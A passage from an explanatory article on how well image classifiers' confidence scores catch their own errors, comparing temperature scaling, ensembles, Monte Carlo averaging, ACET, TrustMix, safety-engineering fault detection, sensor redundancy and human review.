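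| JSIEC, an outside dataset | 67% | 85.0% |
| RFMiD, another outside dataset | 59% | 66.5% |

The system rejected more of the outside images, so its confidence responded to the change, but not enough. It was still wrong about a third of the RFMiD images it accepted.

### Temperature scaling

If a network's confidence is consistently too high, temperature scaling can lower it. This method divides all the logits by one number, the temperature, chosen to minimize cross-entropy loss on held-out images.

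Take logits of 4, 1 and 0 for "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "empty road".

| Temperature | Logits after division | Softmax values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 1, 0 | 0.94, 0.05, 0.02 |
| 2 | 2, 0.5, 0 | 0.74, 0.16, 0.10 |

The network still predicts "pedestrian", but with a confidence of 0.74 instead of 0.94. If about 74% of such predictions are right, the new score is accurate and the old one was too high.

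Suppose two photographs, one of a pedestrian and the other of a cyclist, both produce these logits. The network gives them the same label, which is right for only one of them. Temperature scaling lowers its confidence in both predictions from 0.94 to 0.74, so a threshold of 0.9 that accepted both before scaling now rejects both. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 to recover the right prediction also brings back the wrong one. No temperature can separate them, because the calculation uses only the logits.

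*Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020) claims that temperature scaling leaves the whole ranking of predictions by confidence unchanged. This is exactly true with two classes but only roughly true with more. For example, an image with logits of 10, 9 and 0 has a confidence of 0.73, and one with logits of 1.8, 0 and 0 has a confidence of 0.75. At a temperature of 2, these confidences become 0.62 and 0.55, so the order reverses.

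In practice, when temperature scaling reverses which of two answers has the higher confidence, it doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues measured the AUC, here the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, for three networks on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. A temperature fitted on held-out images lowered the AUC in all six cases, by 0.002 to 0.018. Even a temperature fitted on the test images raised it by no more than about 0.002.

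### A calibrated score can still be a poor filter

Calibrating a network's confidence is a different goal from separating its errors from its correct answers. Suppose a network is right 80% of the time and gives every correct answer a confidence of 0.99 and every wrong one 0.98. It is badly overconfident, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.19, yet rejecting answers below 0.985 removes every error and keeps every correct answer. A network with the same accuracy that gives every answer a confidence of 0.80 is perfectly calibrated, but any threshold that rejects its errors also rejects its correct answers.

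A system that weighs the harm of a false alarm against the harm of a miss needs calibrated scores, so that about 90% of predictions scored 0.9 are correct. It also needs separation, meaning that right answers score higher than wrong ones. Without it, the system has to reject many right answers to avoid a few wrong ones.

Methods that reduce overconfidence can make errors harder to detect. Label smoothing, a common remedy, sets the training target for the correct class slightly below 1. When Zhu and colleagues used it on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the AUC for separating correct answers from errors by confidence fell from 0.901 to 0.814. At the threshold that kept 95% of correct answers, the share of errors getting through rose only from 43.3% to 46.0%. Most of the damage must therefore occur at stricter thresholds, where the remaining errors are the most confident ones, so it would most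 affect people who raise the threshold for safety.

Methods such as focal loss may make errors harder to detect because they lower confidence on every image, so easy images lose the very high scores that set them apart from hard ones. The harm varies, however. On CIFAR-100, focal loss cut the ResNet's expected calibration error from 0.150 to 0.057, while its AUC fell only from 0.849 to 0.846. On CIFAR-10, the AUC rose slightly.

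Scores designed to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs are often worse than plain softmax at detecting ordinary mistakes. The energy score, for example, is high when the logits are large, which usually means that the image resembles the training data. An image with logits of 10, 9 and 0 gets a much higher energy score than one with logits of 4, 1 and 0, even though its softmax confidence is lower (73% versus 94%). On CIFAR-100, switching from softmax to the energy score lowered the AUC for detecting the ResNet's mistakes from 0.849 to 0.768.

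Misclassified images of known classes tend to lie between two of those classes, while many out-of-distribution (OOD) images lie far from all of them. A score that rejects images in one region may accept those in the other, so a system that will encounter both kinds needs to be tested on both. Zhu and colleagues propose training that looks for flat regions of the loss, as the optimiser SAM does, and report that it improved detection of both misclassified and OOD images.

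### Averaging several networks

An ensemble provides information that one network's logits lack. Suppose three separately trained networks are given an image of a cyclist and score "pedestrian" at 0.96, 0.40 and 0.20. The first score alone would pass a threshold of 0.9, but the average of 0.52 would not. If all three networks had learned the same misleading cue, they might all give 0.96, and the average would pass too.

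Training several networks takes a lot of computation, so Monte Carlo dropout gets varied answers from a single network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units at each step. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this after training, runs the same image through the network many times and averages the answers.

Njieutcheu Tassi developed a third approach, Monte Carlo averaging. It treats each network in an ensemble as two parts, a feature extractor that turns the image into a list of numbers and a classifier that turns the list into softmax values. The method averages the features from two networks and gives the result to the classifier of one of them. It repeats this for every ordered pair, including each network paired with itself, and averages all the answers:

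prediction = average over all pairs (m, n) of classifier m applied to ½ × (features from m + features from n)

Separately trained networks learn very different features. When classifiers received only another network's features, a CIFAR-10 ensemble's accuracy fell from 89.5% to 17.7%. Mixing in the other network's features half and half disturbs the classifier's input, which is meant to lower confidence in doubtful predictions without changing secure ones.

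The dissertation compares these methods on four image datasets. These are the CIFAR-10 results for its larger CNNs. The "mixture" applies Monte Carlo dropout to every network in an ensemble. Time is the mean inference time in seconds, measured on 100 test images.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single CNN | 86.0% | 0.021 | 0.06 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 85.8% | 0.152 | 1.33 |
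| Ensemble | 90.2% | 0.068 | 1.22 |
| Mixture | 89.7% | 0.198 | 22.30 |
| Monte Carlo averaging | 89.8% | 0.205 | 5.00 |

Njieutcheu Tassi studied how well confidence separates correct predictions from false ones by comparing its average on correctly classified test images with its average on three kinds of input that cause false predictions.

| Method | Right answers | Unfamiliar objects | Altered structure | Added noise |
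|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single CNN | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Ensemble | 0.96 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Mixture | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Monte Carlo averaging | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.30 |

Most of the gain on unfamiliar objects came from the ensemble, which cut confidence on them from 0.88 to 0.38 without lowering it on right answers. Monte Carlo averaging lowered confidence on both. The confidence gap between right answers and unfamiliar objects grew from 0.58 to 0.64, and for noisy images from 0.44 to 0.53, but the gap for images with altered structure hardly changed. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, the gap for unfamiliar objects shrank by about 0.01.

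Monte Carlo averaging has the higher expected calibration error (ECE) because it is underconfident. It classified 89.8% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly with an average confidence of only 0.69, so a system with a fixed confidence threshold would refer far too many cases. That is usually safer than referring too few. Running time matters more for a vehicle, and the method took about 80 times as long as a single CNN, though less than a quarter as long as the mixture.

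Njieutcheu Tassi tried to reduce the underconfidence by averaging logits instead of softmax values. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the ECE of Monte Carlo averaging from 0.205 to 0.154 and that of the ensemble from 0.068 to 0.027. But the ensemble's confidence on noisy images rose from about 0.5 to 0.85, because one network with very large logits can dominate the average. For example, if one of two networks favours "pedestrian" over "cyclist" by 10 logits and the other favours "cyclist" by 2, their softmax values for "pedestrian" average 0.56. Averaging their logits instead gives "pedestrian" a lead of 4, which corresponds to a softmax value of 0.98.

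These experiments don't address the dissertation's question in its most practical case, the one in ten ordinary test images that the networks got wrong. The false predictions all came from unfamiliar or deliberately altered images. Average confidence also reveals little about the most confident errors. A group of errors with an average confidence of 0.30 can still include some above 0.9, and the dissertation does not count them.

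### Teaching a network to be unsure about noise

Hein and colleagues tried to deal with unfamiliar inputs during training. Half of each training batch consisted of ordinary images with their labels. The other half was noise, made either from random pixels or by shuffling the pixels of training images, and then smoothed. The loss had two parts:

loss = cross-entropy on the images + average log of the highest softmax value on the noise

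The second part is smallest when all classes get the same confidence, so training pushes the network towards 0.1 for each of ten classes. This was enough for plain noise but not for noise altered to raise the confidence. The full method, ACET, therefore uses an idea from adversarial training. It searches for the version of each noise image that produces the highest confidence, changing each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. It then penalises the confidence on that version.

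The table gives the share of unfamiliar images whose confidence exceeded the threshold that kept 95% of each network's own test images.

| Network trained on | Unfamiliar images | Ordinary training | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Clothing | 12.1% | 0.3% |
| Handwritten digits | Handwritten letters | 37.4% | 31.3% |
| House numbers | Classrooms | 32.4% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 78.3% | 11.8% |
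| CIFAR-10 | Classrooms | 66.7% | 67.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 photographs | 71.5% | 71.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 86.5% | 34.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Classrooms | 88.7% | 88.1% |

ACET helps a lot when the unfamiliar images look nothing like the training images, but hardly at all when both are photographs of everyday things. It did not reduce accuracy much, and the CIFAR-10 network's test error was slightly lower with ACET (8.4%) than without it (8.9%).

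ACET would probably do little to prevent phantom objects, such as a roadside statue detected as a pedestrian, because the statue looks far more like a pedestrian than like noise. The method is better suited to images from a broken camera or a corrupted file.

The theorem about ReLU networks also applies to networks trained with ACET. The CIFAR-10 network still reached 99.9% confidence when Hein and colleagues scaled up noise far enough, though ACET raised the median factor needed from 8.1 to 45.3. For the CIFAR-100 network, the median factor stayed at 9.9. After the scaled noise was returned to the valid pixel range, the CIFAR-10 network still gave 3.4% of it a confidence above 95%, compared with 99.9% of it without ACET. The house-number network trained with ACET did so for 50.2%.

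### Recalibration for real-world shifts

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison of remedies under distribution shift, in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* They used shifts that occur in practice instead of artificial blur and noise.

| Task | What changes between training and testing |
|---|---|
| Living17: 17 kinds of animal | Subtypes |
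| Entity30: 30 broad categories | Subtypes |
| Tissue slides | Staining method |
| Chest X-rays: diseased or not | Scanner, patients, how common disease is |
| Retina photographs: diabetic retinopathy | Scanner, patients, how common disease is |
| Mammograms: breast density | Scanner |
| Wildlife cameras: 182 classes | Location, how common each class is |
| DomainNet: 345 classes | Type of image, how common each class is |

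The researchers trained 420 models. Of these, 240 started from random weights and used six designs, five of them CNNs. The other 180 started from foundation models, large networks such as CLIP and DINOv2 that other teams had pretrained on huge image collections. The researchers trained each design with five versions of the training loss, then applied ten recalibration methods.

Recalibration normally uses ordinary held-out images from the training source. The most surprising result is that adding a few pictures of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, gave the best calibration under shift for single models. This worked for mammograms, tissue slides and photographs of animals. Adding about 10% as many texture images as ordinary ones worked well.

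Plain temperature scaling with textures did at least as well as an energy-based method designed for shifts. After accounting for the textures, Roschewitz and colleagues found no significant difference between the recalibration methods. Much of the newer method's apparent advantage came from its extra images.

The textures probably work by making recalibration lower the network's confidence further. Suppose a network is right on 900 of 1,000 ordinary held-out images, and recalibration adds 100 texture images that all count as errors. Accuracy on the mixture is 82%, so the fitted temperature will tend to lower confidence below the 90% that suits ordinary images. The lower confidence is closer to the network's actual accuracy if a new scanner later reduces that accuracy to 75%, but it is too low for ordinary images. Roschewitz and colleagues found this trade-off on several datasets, where better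 calibration under shift came with worse calibration on ordinary images.

Recalibrating on ordinary photographs alone worsened calibration under severe distribution shift for some of the newer networks that Hekler and colleagues tested.

Changing the training loss helped mainly when the model wasn't recalibrated afterwards. The best loss combined label smoothing with entropy regularisation, which penalises softmax values that concentrate on one class. Without recalibration, it had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight datasets, and on Living17 and Entity30 its ECE was half that of ordinary cross-entropy. After recalibration, no training loss was consistently better than cross-entropy.

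Models that started from foundation models were better calibrated under distribution shift regardless of the recalibration method, and a further test indicated that this was due to the pretraining rather than the models' size. This finding is more useful to someone choosing a new system than to someone who has to keep an existing CNN, because most of these foundation models are vision transformers.

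Ensembles of three models also improved calibration on both ordinary and shifted images. Temperature scaling worked better on shifted images when applied to each model before averaging, and better on ordinary images when applied after averaging. Textures, which had helped single models, often made ensembles worse, perhaps because averaging had already lowered the ensembles' confidence enough. The best overall combination was an ensemble of fine-tuned foundation models, each temperature-scaled on ordinary images before averaging.

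All of these results use ECE and the Brier score. These metrics show which models' probabilities are more reliable in a new hospital or forest, but not how many errors would pass a confidence threshold of 0.9.

### Falling back on a default

A single temperature applies the same adjustment to every image. *TrustMix* (Ziomek, Osborne and Teh, 2026) instead adjusts each prediction according to how unusual the image is. It measures how far the image's internal features lie from those of the training data, then blends the network's logits with a fixed set of default logits. The network's logits get less weight as the distance grows, and the prediction for an extremely distant image is the default.

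The researchers fitted the weights using only ordinary held-out images. Some of these are stranger than others, so the method can learn from them how quickly the network becomes unreliable as images get stranger. Removing the strangest held-out images usually did more harm than removing the same number at random.

The table gives the ECE for a WideResNet (a CNN) on CIFAR-100 and for a vision transformer on ImageNet. "Corrupted" means the images were corrupted at the highest of the five standard severities.

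| Method | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, corrupted | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.063 | 0.288 | 0.058 | 0.028 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.041 | 0.225 | 0.034 | 0.101 |
| TrustMix | 0.033 | 0.192 | 0.018 | 0.021 |

On ImageNet, temperature scaling made the transformer's calibration on corrupted images more than three times worse, and TrustMix avoided this. On CIFAR-100, TrustMix had the lowest average expected calibration error on corrupted images, but that error was still high at 0.192, and with three runs per method the difference from temperature scaling could be due to chance.

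The method works only if distance predicts error. On the three image benchmarks, the rank correlation between distance and the network's loss was between 0.32 and 0.40, which is useful but far from perfect. The correlation may be lower for the cases that matter most here, such as the new subtypes that Su and colleagues tested, because these were no further from the class centres than familiar subtypes were.

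### Do elaborate scores beat plain softmax?

Researchers have proposed many other scores for catching errors, and usually report that theirs does better than softmax. Jaeger, Lüth and Klein (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, argued that separate research communities had left competing methods or important sources of failure out of their tests. In a large comparison covering all the relevant methods and failure sources, they found that plain softmax confidence performed best overall.

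*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reports that in careful evaluations, elaborate scores rarely detected errors better than simple ones. It also describes a benchmark on medical images under distribution shift in which no single score was best across all settings.

*Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that examines a network's internal layers instead of its output. The method compresses the values in several layers, groups similar patterns and checks whether an image's path through the network is typical of its predicted class. It could flag, for instance, an image labelled "dog" whose middle-layer values resembled those for furniture. The paper reports better detection of mistakes, OOD images and adversarial attacks than earlier methods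 achieved.

That check uses information that softmax discards, so it could in principle separate two images with identical logits. But the experiments covered only two networks, one CNN and one transformer, and the field's history is a reason to wait for an independent comparison. Softmax was the best available filter overall in Jaeger and colleagues' comparison, but it still let through 247 errors in the CIFAR-10 example.

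### What safety engineers ask of a confidence score

In *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*, Aravantinos and Schlicht approach the problem from the perspective of the car industry, where engineers have long built systems from parts that sometimes fail. They argue that it makes no sense to call a neural network safe by itself, because safety is a property of a whole system, such as a car.

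In one scheme, a confidence score serves as a fault detector while the car is driving. Engineers first list the faults that matter, more specifically than "false positive". For example, mistaking a car for a pedestrian and mistaking a tree for one might be separate entries. They then need a way to detect each fault and a planned reaction to it. Finally, they measure the detector's diagnostic coverage, the share of faults it catches.

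This replaces the vague question of whether a score is realistic with one that a test can answer. At the threshold that kept 95% of right answers, coverage was about 57% for the CIFAR-10 ResNet and 34% for the same design on CIFAR-100. A calibrated score with low coverage would be of little use as a safety mechanism. Coverage also has to be measured on a test set that resembles the conditions where the system will be used, since the retina system's threshold performed so differently at other sites.

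In *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020), Willers, Sudholt and colleagues at the manufacturer Bosch suggested two further reactions for a car, an emergency manoeuvre and a handover to the driver. Like the fallbacks Guo and colleagues described, both depend on the network reporting low confidence.

Willers and colleagues also warn that standard error counts don't reflect the consequences of each error. For a car travelling at 30 km/h, failing to detect a pedestrian 500 metres ahead is not dangerous, but the usual measures count it the same as missing someone directly in front. Diagnostic coverage could be misleading in the same way if most of the faults detected are harmless.

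### A second sensor

A check that does not depend on the network's confidence can catch errors that a confidence threshold misses. Suppose a camera system and a lidar system each report a phantom obstacle in 1% of frames, and the car brakes only if both report an obstacle. If the errors are independent, both will be wrong in one frame in 10,000.

Aravantinos and Schlicht note that redundancy reduces failures only if the failures are independent. If a tenth of the camera's false detections come from something that also causes a false detection in the lidar, such as a mannequin, both sensors will report the same false object in at least one frame in 1,000. That is ten times the rate expected if their errors were independent. Melotti and colleagues found that camera and lidar versions of the same CNN were both highly confident when wrong, but they did not report how often both were wrong about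 the same object.

Requiring two systems to agree also increases misses. If each system misses 2% of real pedestrians, independently of the other, the pair will fail to agree on almost 4% of them. Where a miss can kill someone, engineers may prefer to have the car brake when either system reports a person, and accept more false alarms. A second system can also interfere with the first, as the two sets of radars in Uber's test vehicles could have done.

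The independence condition also applies to ensembles. Networks trained on X-rays from the same two hospitals will probably all learn to use the marker in the corner. Their agreement then reflects their shared training data more than the patient's condition.

### Human review

If a system refers only its low-confidence cases to a person, that person never sees the confident errors. In the CIFAR-10 example, a reviewer would look at 794 images and could correct up to 323 mistakes. The other 247 mistakes would go uncorrected, however skilled the reviewer was.

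In the MASAI breast screening trial, only a radiologist could recall a woman, whatever score the software gave, so a confident false alarm could not trigger a recall on its own. Reviewing every alarm is practical when alarms are few or a false one has serious consequences. It takes more work than reviewing only the doubtful cases, and it cannot catch misses, because they raise no alarm.

The reviewers also have to judge independently of the software. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, wrong suggestions swayed many of the radiologists. Even a correct review isn't enough if people still act on an alert that the reviewers have cancelled, as happened in Baltimore County.

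Reviewers can also check a random sample of accepted predictions, which takes less work. If they rechecked 1% of the 9,206 accepted CIFAR-10 answers, they would look at 92 images and expect to find two or three errors. This would not protect people affected by errors outside the sample. But repeating the check over several months would show whether predictions above the threshold were becoming less reliable, which confidence scores alone cannot show.
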